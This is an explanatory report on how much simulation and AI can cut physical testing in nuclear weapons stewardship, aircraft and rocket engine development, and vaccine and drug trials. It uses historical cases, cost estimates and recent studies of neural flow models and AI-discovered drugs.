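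The Soviet bomb project is a rough check on this reasoning, because Soviet spies had obtained much of the American design work. The first Soviet test still came in 1949, four years after the American one, and Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the project. The war had devastated the country, so the comparison does not show how much time the stolen knowledge saved, but it suggests that the knowledge did little to reduce the industrial work.

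### Replacing explosions with simulation

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The laboratories would design a weapon, explode it and use the results in the next design. At the height of the Cold War they carried out about one test a week. President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium in 1992, President Clinton extended it, and the country has not tested since.

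Stockpile stewardship replaced nuclear testing. In *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016) recall that its planners, led by Reis, expected it to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme. The planners also estimated that within a decade they would need computers 10,000 times faster than the best of 1993. Computing speed would have to improve about twice as fast as under Moore's law, the expectation that it would double every 18 months.

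Scientists divided a weapon's operation into a sequence of steps, studied each one with models and experiments, and then recombined them in large simulation codes (Department of Energy, 2017). They check these codes in two ways.

One way to check the simulation codes is to compare their results with the old tests. George Miller, a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who helped to plan the programme, writes that while testing continued, designers adjusted their codes to match individual explosions, and sometimes needed different adjustments for weapons of the same family. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, Miller (2025) reports that the laboratories can now match all the tests in broad categories of warhead at once, often without changing the settings much. This is better evidence that the physics in the code is right, because a code with enough adjustable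 settings can match a past result without being able to predict the next one.

The other check uses new experiments that involve no nuclear explosion. Scientists take X-ray images of materials under extreme pressure, use lasers to reach the temperatures found in a nuclear explosion, and run "subcritical" experiments, in which plutonium never sustains a chain reaction. Some of these experiments provide details that nuclear tests could not, because a test revealed overall quantities such as the energy released but very little about what happened inside the device.

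Old measurements turned out to contain information that nobody could extract at the time. From the 1960s, simulations of past tests seemed to show energy disappearing, which would violate conservation of energy. Scientists took about five decades to solve the puzzle with better theory and simulation, and they confirmed the answer with new experiments. DeBardeleben expects old records to gain value as AI runs more simulations, provided the records describe the instruments' calibration and the measurement conditions.

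Accelerated experiments have also shortened some of the waiting. Plutonium metal had existed for barely 50 years when the programme began, so nobody knew how it would behave in old weapons. The laboratories mixed in plutonium-238, which decays faster, and between 2000 and 2004 they aged samples by the equivalent of 60 years, roughly 15 times faster than natural ageing. As of 2016, nobody had seen helium bubbles merge and make the metal swell and weaken, as many experts had predicted from theory. In 2006 the laboratories estimated that the plutonium parts in most types of weapon would last at least 85 years.

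### What the codes still cannot predict

Miller acknowledges that no single approach to simulation can yet reproduce the whole test record. He considers simulation valid only for changes that stay close to designs in that record and leave a comfortable margin against failure. Until recently, the laboratories were refurbishing old weapons, which he compares to restoring a 1980s Chevrolet. They are now starting on designs that differ in some details from anything they have tested. Reis and colleagues noted in 2016 that data on how aged plutonium behaves under the conditions inside an exploding weapon were incomplete.

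The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, shows that similar codes can miss important effects when they have no earlier success to match. It was built to make a small capsule of fuel undergo nuclear fusion and ignite. The best codes available during planning suggested that this would work, but by 2016 it still had not, because small flaws distorted the capsule far more than anyone had expected. Even a supporting membrane 110 nanometres thick, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair, could disturb it substantially. The laser finally achieved ignition in December 2022, after years of improvements to simulations, instruments and materials. The codes had been right that ignition was possible, but scientists needed many experiments to learn what it required.

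Simulation has therefore replaced explosive testing where the weapons were existing designs or close variants, and where over a thousand explosions had already supplied measurements for checking the codes. The planners of 1943 had no such measurements. Even with today's computers, they would have had to wait for a reactor-made sample of plutonium to learn how much plutonium-240 it contained.

Ending tests also did not remove the need for factories. In 1974 Miller took over a group whose design had failed, and within about four months the laboratory and its factories had developed, built and successfully tested a replacement. He says the main bottleneck today is the capacity of the factories that make weapon parts, which explosive testing would not increase.

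### The argument over testing again

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992, so the laboratories' confidence in its weapons has not been checked by a test explosion since. Mark Schneider, a defence analyst who wants to resume testing, argues that the weapons are becoming less reliable and that the laboratories have a vested interest in declaring them sound. Miller replies that explosive tests never proved reliability either. There were too few to measure it statistically, and the tested devices often differed from the weapons in service. Certification always depended on expert judgement, with tests as one part of the evidence.

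Miller is defending a programme he helped create, and much of the evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. But he did change his mind after telling Congress in 1992 that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing. He now thinks the greatest risk at the laboratories is overconfidence, and he recommends a thorough outside review, which they last had in 1999. He thinks a few demonstration tests would probably succeed and could make the overconfidence worse.

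The decision to resume testing may not depend on the technical case. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech on the treaty banning nuclear tests, President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis" after unconfirmed American accusations that Russia and China have carried out very small tests. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, so the United States has the most test measurements. Experts told Losey for *Experts* (2025), a Defense News article, that other countries would respond to American tests with their own and could catch up.

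Schneider compares the present system to putting new aircraft into service without flying them first. Miller answers that nearly all modern aircraft fly as designed on their first flight, although he grants that their makers still test them extensively.

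## Aircraft and rocket engines: how much testing simulation has replaced

Aerospace engineers used wind tunnels before the first powered flight and have used the fastest available computers since about 1980. Unlike nuclear weapons designers, they never had to stop testing, so they were free to use simulation only where it saved time or money. Their records therefore show fairly well which tests a computer can replace.

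### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

Wilbur and Orville Wright designed their 1901 glider from published figures, and it produced only a third of the lift they had predicted, according to NASA. They had used a standard formula:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on a wing's shape and angle, and the Wrights took it from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The multiplier k, known as Smeaton's coefficient, came from 18th-century work on windmills. Engineers had accepted a value of 0.005 for almost 150 years. The brothers' own flights indicated a value of about 0.0033, and NASA puts the modern value at 0.00326. Using the lower value reduces the predicted lift by only a third, so the glider was still producing about half the lift predicted.

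If the Wright brothers had looked for the rest of the error by building one glider a year, a workable design might have taken several lifetimes, according to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*. Instead, they first mounted a small model wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle and rode it around Dayton, Ohio. This test confirmed that something was wrong but was too crude to measure the error, so they built a wind tunnel with a test section 16 inches across.

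In October and November 1901, the Wrights tried about 200 wing shapes, mainly to get the wind tunnel working properly, and then formally measured 38 models. By mid-December they had found, to their surprise, that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. The tables applied to Lilienthal's wings, but the Wrights had used them for wings with a different ratio of length to width, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*. They also found a more efficient curve that peaked about a quarter of the way back from the front edge.

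The Wrights corrected Smeaton's coefficient by reasoning from flights they had already made. The effect of a wing's proportions was harder to work out from the figures they had. They sped up their work with a physical test that was easier than flying, which let them try more wing shapes in one autumn than they could have flown in their lifetimes.

### The F-1 engine

Some tests are harder to replace with simulation. Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Each engine had an injector, a metal plate about a metre across that sprayed kerosene and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber. Burning propellant creates pressure waves, which grow if they make the propellant burn faster in step with them. This growth, called combustion instability, can destroy an engine.

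Engineers ran 44 full-scale injector tests between January 1959 and May 1960. Oefelein and Yang (1993) report in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* that pressure waves arose spontaneously in 20 of these tests and became larger than the average chamber pressure. In later designs, the waves typically spun around the chamber about 450 to 540 times a second.

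Project First, an all-out effort that ran from October 1962 to September 1966, accounted for about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the F-1's development, or about ten a week. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* reports that these tests covered 210 injector designs.

An engine that ran smoothly once might still become unstable on a later flight, so the engineers set off small bombs inside running engines. Each explosion raised the pressure by roughly as much again as its average, and the engineers timed how long the disturbance took to die away. Two changes helped most in the early part of the project:

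- **Baffles.** These metal walls divided the face of the injector into compartments and blocked waves travelling sideways. Designs without them never recovered from a bomb.
- **Wider fuel holes.** These slowed the fuel and produced larger droplets, so it burned further from the injector, where the waves had less effect. In one baffled design, widening the holes from 4.22 to 5.79 millimetres halved the fuel's speed. Disturbances that had previously persisted now died away in 183 milliseconds on average, although individual tests ranged from 10 to 530.

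Fixes for instability often had drawbacks. In a series of 25 tests, a ring around the edge of the injector damped every disturbance within 20 milliseconds, but it reduced the engine's efficiency. According to NASA, 65 engines of the final design flew on 13 Saturn Vs without any instability.

Engineers could not work out a fix from theory because too many processes affected one another. Jets of propellant collided, broke into droplets, evaporated, mixed and burned, and each step changed the pressure waves and was changed by them. Research on the problem was still at an early stage in the 1950s. Small chambers with transparent walls let researchers watch the combustion, but these chambers could not reach half the F-1's pressure.

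Theory helped engineers decide what to try. Work at Princeton had suggested that a spinning wave depended on the propellants burning close to the injector, so engineers had a reason to move the burning further away. Full-scale firings then showed whether a change worked and what drawbacks it had. Better theorists might have reduced the number of firings, but over 90% of Project First's firings already tested refinements of one basic injector pattern. Even in 1993, Oefelein and Yang considered full-scale test data the most reliable source for designing better engines.

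### Why turbulence is expensive to compute

Much of the difficulty in both engines and wings comes from turbulence, in which a flow breaks up into eddies of many sizes. Engineers judge how turbulent a flow will be from its Reynolds number:

Reynolds number = speed × length ÷ kinematic viscosity

The length is the object's, such as a wing's, and kinematic viscosity is a fluid's resistance to flow relative to its density. The Reynolds number is low for syrup flowing slowly off a spoon and in the tens of millions for an airliner's wing at cruising speed.

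Physicists have known the equations of fluid flow since the 19th century. A direct simulation solves them on a grid fine enough to capture the smallest eddies. By a standard estimate, the number of grid points grows as the Reynolds number to the power 9/4, because the smallest eddies shrink and the grid has to become finer in all three dimensions. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, and their number grows as the power 3/4. Multiplying the two gives:

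cost ∝ Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³

Raising the Reynolds number tenfold therefore takes about a thousand times as much computation. *Direct numerical simulation of water-ethanol flows in a T-mixer* (2016) uses the same cube rule and describes flows with Reynolds numbers of only 1,000 to 10,000 as demanding to simulate. Going from 10,000 to 10 million would take about a billion times as much computation.

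Large-eddy simulation needs less computing power because it calculates only the larger eddies and estimates the effect of the rest. Near a surface, even the important eddies are tiny, so some versions also replace the flow there with a simplified model. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, calculated how the computing power required grows for air flowing along a surface.

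| Method | Cost grows as the Reynolds number to the power | Extra cost for ten times the Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 2.91 | About 810 times |
| Large-eddy simulation, computed down to the surface | 2.72 | About 520 times |
| Large-eddy simulation with a simplified model near the surface | 1.14 | About 14 times |

Yang and Griffin estimate that direct simulation needs about 100 times as much computing power as the second method. If computing power doubled every two years, closing that gap would take about 13 years. The third row suggests that a good approximation can reduce computing time far more than faster chips can, and AI could speed up the search for such approximations.

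The usual industrial method, Reynolds-averaged simulation (RANS), takes even less computing power. It calculates only the average flow and represents all the turbulence with a formula. Zafar (2026), in *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations of Wing and Aircraft*, calls it an industrial workhorse. Designers mostly want averages such as lift and drag, so they rarely need to predict individual eddies, which are chaotic.

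Errors come from the formula for turbulence. In *Physics-guided surrogate learning enables zero-shot control of turbulent wings* (2026), RANS predicted about 10% less drag for a wing than large-eddy simulation did. Both methods agreed on whether a change to the wing would raise or lower each component of drag. An engineer could use such a result to choose between two designs, but it would be a poor basis for guaranteeing an airline's fuel costs.

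### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

Boeing's airliners give the clearest count of tests that simulation has replaced. The company developed the 767 around 1980 and the 787 in the 2000s. Its published numbers don't quite agree:

| Source | Wings tested for the 767 | Wings tested for the 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing (2003) | More than 50 | No more than a dozen (planned) |
| Ball (2008), in *Contributions of CFD to the 787* | 77 | 11 |
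| Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009) | About 77 | 7 |

The last two rows both come from Doug Ball, a chief engineer at Boeing, and the lower figure may cover a narrower set of wings. Either way, the drop is large. Engineers now try designs on a computer first and build physical models of only the promising ones.

Total wind-tunnel testing fell by much less, about 50% according to Ball, probably because simulation is best at rejecting poor wings, while the surviving designs still need testing at many speeds and angles and with their flaps out for landing. Boeing was still using tunnels at nine locations in five countries. For the 787, the factor k, by which better reasoning shrinks the physical work, was about 7 for wings but only about 2 for tunnel testing as a whole.

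Boeing used simulation to do more analysis as well as to finish sooner. Its engineers could handle six or seven load cases (combinations of forces on the aircraft) for the 707 in the 1950s. By 2009 they had designed thousands to run on a supercomputer. The extra analysis improved the aircraft but used up some of the time that faster computing had saved.

### Flow models that learn from simulations

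A single detailed simulation can still take hours. Engineers are training neural networks on thousands of simulations to predict the flow around a new shape in seconds or less. These networks are often very accurate on shapes similar to the ones they were trained on.

Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, trained a network on 28,856 simulated flows around 4,239 wings. They then trained it further on about 450 simulated flows around variants of the Common Research Model, a standard NASA test aircraft. The network's average error in predicting pressure and friction on the wing's surface was 0.36% of their range. A network trained only on the 450 flows had an error about six times as large. Those 450 simulations took 30 hours on 160 processors, and the finished network makes a prediction in about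 30 milliseconds.

Accuracy falls sharply on unfamiliar shapes. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested networks trained on simulations of one type of car. The best two had pressure errors of about 0.04 on that type. On two other collections of simulated cars, their errors were 0.73 to 1.27, or 17 to 34 times as large.

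Training on more varied shapes helps. In *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*, Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026) trained a network on six combined collections of cars and wings, then tested it on four kinds of object not in the training data. Their error measure is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for predicting zero everywhere.

| New object | Error with no new examples | Error after eight new simulations | Error of an untrained network given the same eight |
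|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified car | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Submarine | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Combat aircraft | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Airliner with its flaps out | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Nerrise and colleagues found less benefit from earlier training. Adapting an existing network beat training a new one from scratch in fewer than half of their comparisons. They had trained each existing network on one collection instead of six, which may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues also allowed only 400 steps of further training in their main comparison, which favours a network that has already been trained.

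The airliner was the hardest case for Zhou and colleagues, and its data are also the most expensive. *HiLiftAeroML* (2026) provides 1,800 large-eddy simulations of an airliner with its flaps out, each on a grid of 300 to 500 million cells. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the computing cost millions of dollars. The simulations agreed well with wind-tunnel measurements of reference designs. But networks trained on them performed poorly at steep angles, where the air separates from the wing, which is one of the conditions in which engineers most need reliable predictions.

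All the errors so far compare a network with a simulation. *CarBench* (2025), a benchmark for car aerodynamics, warns that such scores leave out any difference between the simulation and a real flow. In Yang, Gholami and colleagues' study of wings, the 0.36% error is relative to RANS, so the network would reproduce any errors in RANS itself.

Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues (2026), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model via Experimental Wind-Tunnel*, measured the difference between simulation and wind-tunnel results. Their network, trained on 2,300 simulations of the Common Research Model, reproduced the simulated forces almost perfectly but did not match the pressures in a real wind tunnel, especially around the shock wave on the wing. One possible reason is that the metal model bent under the load, while the simulated wing stayed rigid.

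They then trained a small additional network on wind-tunnel measurements at 14 combinations of speed and angle. On four combinations held back from training, the corrected predictions differed from the measurements by an average of 2.3–2.7% of the measured pressure range, which was more accurate than interpolating between the tunnel measurements. A few experiments can therefore correct a model built from thousands of simulations, but all four test angles lay between measured ones, so the result doesn't show how well the correction works outside that range.

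Some networks may need no experimental training data. In *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (2026), researchers further trained a network on idealised simulations of a heavy fluid mixing with a lighter one beneath it. Given the first few frames of a real experiment, the network correctly predicted that the mixing layer would stay confined. This is evidence that a network can learn physics from simulations that carries over to the laboratory. However, predicting a wing's drag to within 1% is much harder, and people still had to run the experiment to check the network's prediction.

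### Prototypes, flight tests and certification

Even a perfect prediction of airflow would leave most of an airliner's testing in place. The 787's wings had to withstand 150% of the highest load expected in service. MIT Technology Review reported that in an April 2009 test at the highest expected load, layers of composite material unexpectedly separated where the wings joined the body. Workers finished reinforcing that aircraft in November. Boeing had tested far fewer wing shapes for the 787 than for the 767, but airflow simulations could not have revealed a weak joint. Better structural simulations might have revealed it, if engineers had known how the material would behave there.

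Flight tests come next. Boeing planned more than 3,000 hours of them for the 787, using six aircraft. According to AirlineRatings' *How are airliners flight tested?*, nine aircraft flew 6,700 hours for the earlier 777, and crews went to Sweden and Alaska for extreme cold and to New Mexico and Australia for extreme heat.

Manufacturers can speed up some durability tests, much as the weapons laboratories sped up the ageing of plutonium. Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) describes a rig that bends a full-size aircraft through about 160 simulated flights a day. The test has passed 63,000 flights, which is well over one service lifetime and would take about 13 months of continuous running. Before that test, engineers broke thousands of small material samples and then tested larger and larger parts.

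Ball hoped in 2008 that certification by simulation would eventually replace certification by demonstration, but asked when and how that would happen. Regulators could change their rules to allow more of it, but they would need evidence that the simulations were reliable. A company also has to set up suppliers and production lines before it can deliver aircraft.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Duraisamy guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows progress in commercial aviation. By that estimate, even perfect AI would make progress only about 1.4 times faster, not ten times.

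The 30% is a guess, and the calculation assumes the other 70% stays fixed. Even if reasoning were instant, a tenfold speed-up would require that 70% to shrink by a factor of seven. Boeing's count of test wings fell by about that much in 25 years, but its total tunnel testing only halved, and nothing similar has happened to flight tests or factories. Duraisamy's conclusion looks reasonable for the next few aircraft, but it is less certain if AI also changes how people build and certify them.

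### Building first or analysing first

Engineers can also save time by building prototypes sooner and learning from their failures. Whether this is faster depends on how long each round of building and testing takes. If a team needs ten rounds when it starts building at once, but only two after a year of analysis, starting at once is faster only if each round takes less than a month and a half.

| Length of each round | Build at once | Analyse for a year first |
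|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 months | 14 months |
| Six months | 60 months | 24 months |

Rocket makers have tried both approaches. NASA's Space Launch System launched successfully on its first flight in November 2022, 12 years after the law that created it. SpaceX built and destroyed a series of Starship prototypes. It lost the first complete rocket minutes after launch in April 2023, and on the fourth flight, 14 months later, both stages came down under control. Frequent flights did not guarantee steady progress, since SpaceX lost the upper stage on three flights in a row in 2025. The two programs are also hard to compare directly because NASA reused Space Shuttle engines, while SpaceX was attempting a larger rocket with two reusable stages.

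If AI cut the year of analysis to a week, analysing first would be the better choice in both rows of the table. But the analysis has to be good enough to cut ten rounds to two, which is more likely for a wing that resembles earlier wings than for a new kind of engine. The F-1's engineers began with rough, heavy test hardware because it was cheap and easy to modify. With the theory they had in 1962, another year of analysis would probably have saved them few of their 2,000 firings.

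## Vaccines and drugs: quick to design, slow to test

Engineers know within minutes whether a rocket engine runs smoothly, but doctors testing a vaccine have to give it to people and then wait, often for months, to see whether they fall ill. Scientists designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in two days, and governments and companies then did almost everything they could to speed up the rest.

### From sequence to authorisation in 342 days

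Moderna, an American biotechnology company, makes vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for building a protein. The vaccine causes a person's cells to build a protein found on the virus's surface, and the immune system responds to it. Researchers can design such a vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence, without the virus itself. Chinese authorities shared the sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on a vaccine design on 13 January, according to Moderna's announcement *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*, carried by Pipeline Review.

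Moderna shipped its first batch on 24 February, as Clinical Trials Arena reports, and a volunteer in Seattle received the first dose on 16 March (Duke-NUS's *Clinical trial volunteer receives world's first dose of a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine*, 2020). NIAID, the NIH institute that helped to develop the vaccine, announced that the large trial began on 27 July (*Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins*, 2020). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use on 18 December.

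| Period in 2020 | Days | What people did | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 January | 2 | Designed the vaccine | Reasoning |
| 13 January–7 February | 25 | Made the first batch | Manufacture |
| 7–24 February | 17 | Tested the batch and shipped it | Quality checks on manufacture |
| 24 February–16 March | 21 | Obtained FDA clearance and prepared the first trial | Review and preparation |
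| 16 March–27 July | 133 | Checked safety, dose and immune response in small trials | Mainly biology, with some preparation |
| 27 July–30 November | 126 | Enrolled about 30,000 volunteers, gave two injections and counted illnesses | Enrolment, biology and waiting for infections |
| 30 November–18 December | 18 | Reviewed the results | Review |

Trials in people took 259 of the 342 days, or 76%. Design took 0.6%, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days.

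The design was quick partly because much of the work was already done. NIH scientists had spent years learning how to hold the surface proteins of related coronaviruses in the shape that produces the most useful antibodies. Moderna had tested other mRNA vaccines in people, including two against influenza strains, according to a company timeline from its founding investor, Flagship Pioneering. Moderna and the NIH had also agreed to treat the new virus as a practice run before anyone had posted its sequence, according to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*.

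Developers saved a great deal of time by overlapping steps they usually take in turn. A company normally finishes one trial, studies the results and raises money before it starts the next. Moderna began a second trial in late May, while doctors were still following the first volunteers, and started the large trial two months later. Production overlapped with testing too. In August the US government ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The Manhattan Project took a similar risk when it built Hanford before measuring the plutonium. The early order allowed vaccinations to begin within days of authorisation, though it did not speed up the trial. The FDA's review took 18 days, compared with the usual six to ten months for a full application, though emergency authorisation has a lower standard of evidence.

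Nobody compressed the four weeks between the two doses, the two weeks or so that immunity then took to build up, or the wait for volunteers to catch the virus. If a vaccine works well, nearly all the illnesses occur in the placebo group, which receives a dummy injection. The wait is then roughly:

months of waiting = illnesses needed ÷ (people on placebo × share who fall ill each month)

If 15,000 people receive a placebo and 0.5% of them fall ill each month, collecting 150 cases takes two months. Doubling either the number of volunteers or the infection rate halves the wait. Moderna had planned its final analysis for 151 cases but had 196 by late November, because infections were surging in the United States. Digital labour might have saved some time here by better forecasting where the virus would spread, which would have helped organisers choose trial sites.

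### Infecting volunteers deliberately

In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed testing Covid-19 vaccines faster through human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus. Because everyone is exposed, about a hundred people may be enough. Giving two doses and waiting for immunity to develop would take about six weeks, and monitoring for infection perhaps another three. The total of about nine weeks is half the 18 that Moderna's large trial took to produce its main results.

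The main objection was that doctors had no reliable treatment for COVID-19, so a volunteer might die. Supporters answered that the risk to a healthy young adult was low, and that society lets people accept comparable risks when they donate a kidney. But a trial in healthy young adults would not have shown how well the vaccine protected older people, who needed it most.

Challenge trials also need physical preparation. Researchers have to grow a suitable batch of virus and find a dose that infects people reliably without making them very ill. Britain announced the first COVID-19 challenge study in October 2020, and researchers infected the first volunteers in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

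Safety checks would have limited the time saved as well. The FDA wanted at least half the participants in a large trial to have two months of follow-up after their last dose. Even if all 30,000 volunteers had joined Moderna's trial on its first day, the follow-up would have taken until late October. A challenge trial could therefore have brought the results forward by at most about five weeks, unless the FDA had accepted less follow-up or the large trial had started earlier. Challenge trials would save more time with a disease that spreads slowly, since an ordinary trial might take years to record enough infections.

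### How long trials take and how many drugs fail

Most medicines take far longer to develop than Moderna's vaccine did. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) puts the average at 12 to 15 years from the start of research. Some of that delay is deliberate. In Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), the pharmacologist David Siderovski describes a ten-year process that regulators intentionally restrict to make sure drugs are safe and effective.

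After a drug passes laboratory and animal tests, companies usually test it in people in three phases. The FDA figures below are from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
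| 3 | 300–3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe in more people? | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 70 reach Phase 2, 23 reach Phase 3 and six pass it, so nearly half fail in Phase 2. Cancer drugs do slightly worse. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that under 5% pass all three phases, which take 10.8 years on average. That average is much longer than the sum of the FDA's ranges, perhaps because cancer trials run long and companies pause between phases.

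If AI raised the Phase 1 pass rate from 70% to 87% and changed nothing else, about eight drugs in a hundred would succeed instead of six. Doubling only the Phase 2 pass rate would raise the number to about 13. Most of the potential gain would therefore come from predicting whether a drug will work, rather than whether people can tolerate it.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

AI has shortened the early part of drug development. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, reports in *AI Meets IPF* that it takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a molecule for trials, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. That saves 1.4 to 2.9 years, which makes a process of 12 to 15 years about 1.1 to 1.3 times faster.

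As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Three drugs that arguably fit that description had reached Phase 3 or a later stage. The AIAIAI.FYI tracker gathers most of the details from company announcements, trial registries and journal papers.

| Drug and company | Disease | Trials and results | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis, a skin disease | In two Phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
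| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Phase 2a, with 71 patients over 12 weeks: those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 ml of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml | Phase 3 with about 320 patients; results around October 2029 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials under way, each planned for 786 people | Results in late 2028 to early 2029 |

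Zasocitinib has the strongest results, but the case for calling it an AI drug is the weakest. Its Phase 3 evidence covers nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026), and it beat a rival drug of the same type in a direct comparison, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. Nimbus Therapeutics, which identified the compound in 2020, used physics simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but they were aimed at a protein that scientists already knew was important. Nimbus's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". An FDA decision is expected in mid-March 2027, about seven years after the compound was identified, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

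Rentosertib is a better test of AI because AI chose both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico went from finding the target to choosing a candidate in about 18 months, and then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers. The later result in patients is encouraging but uncertain. According to AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*, the average change in lung capacity on placebo could plausibly have been between a loss of 116 ml and a gain of 76 ml, and the investigators called the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive".

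Other candidates have failed. Fortune reports that Recursion's drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels was safe but showed little sign of working. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Exscientia dropped a cancer programme after a competitor's data looked weak, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff when its lead drug disappointed.

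The most cited count of successes is by Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at 75 drugs that AI companies had put into trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, of those with results, 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase 1 and four of ten in Phase 2. The Phase 1 rate is well above the industry's usual rate, while the Phase 2 rate is about the same as usual. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including how the body absorbs and clears it, and AI is good at designing molecules with suitable properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on biology that researchers may not have measured.

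That explanation fits the numbers, but with only ten Phase 2 results, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 70%. The Phase 1 advantage is also disputed. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

Much of the remaining delay is recruitment. Each patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial takes the drug for one year, but the trial will last about three. Generate gave its first asthma patient a dose in January 2026 and expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028. More hospitals and more money can shorten recruitment. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), fears that AI will help mostly with statistics and paperwork, not with negotiating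 with hundreds of trial sites and enrolling their patients.

Cheaper drug design could even make the queue for clinical trials longer. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares trials to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. If AI companies bring many more candidates to trials, the trials will compete for the same patients and hospitals unless testing capacity also grows.

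### How much faster biomedical research could become

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated how much AI could speed up a whole biomedical research project. They divided the project into nine tasks: synthesising knowledge, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, obtaining ethics approval and permits, carrying out experiments, analysing data, interpreting results, writing the manuscript and publishing it. Of these, only carrying out experiments is physical work.

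The researchers then collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either less than threefold or very large. They took a twofold speed-up as realistic for both physical and cognitive tasks with present systems. For advanced future systems, they assumed 25-fold for physical tasks and 100-fold for cognitive ones. Present systems would shorten their example project from 36 months to 19.5.

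The higher figures come from narrow tasks done under good conditions. One AI system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in eight minutes, a job that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. A robot chemist carried out 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person doing one every half day. But much of the robot's advantage came from handling 16 samples at once, so a project that needs one long experiment after another would gain much less.

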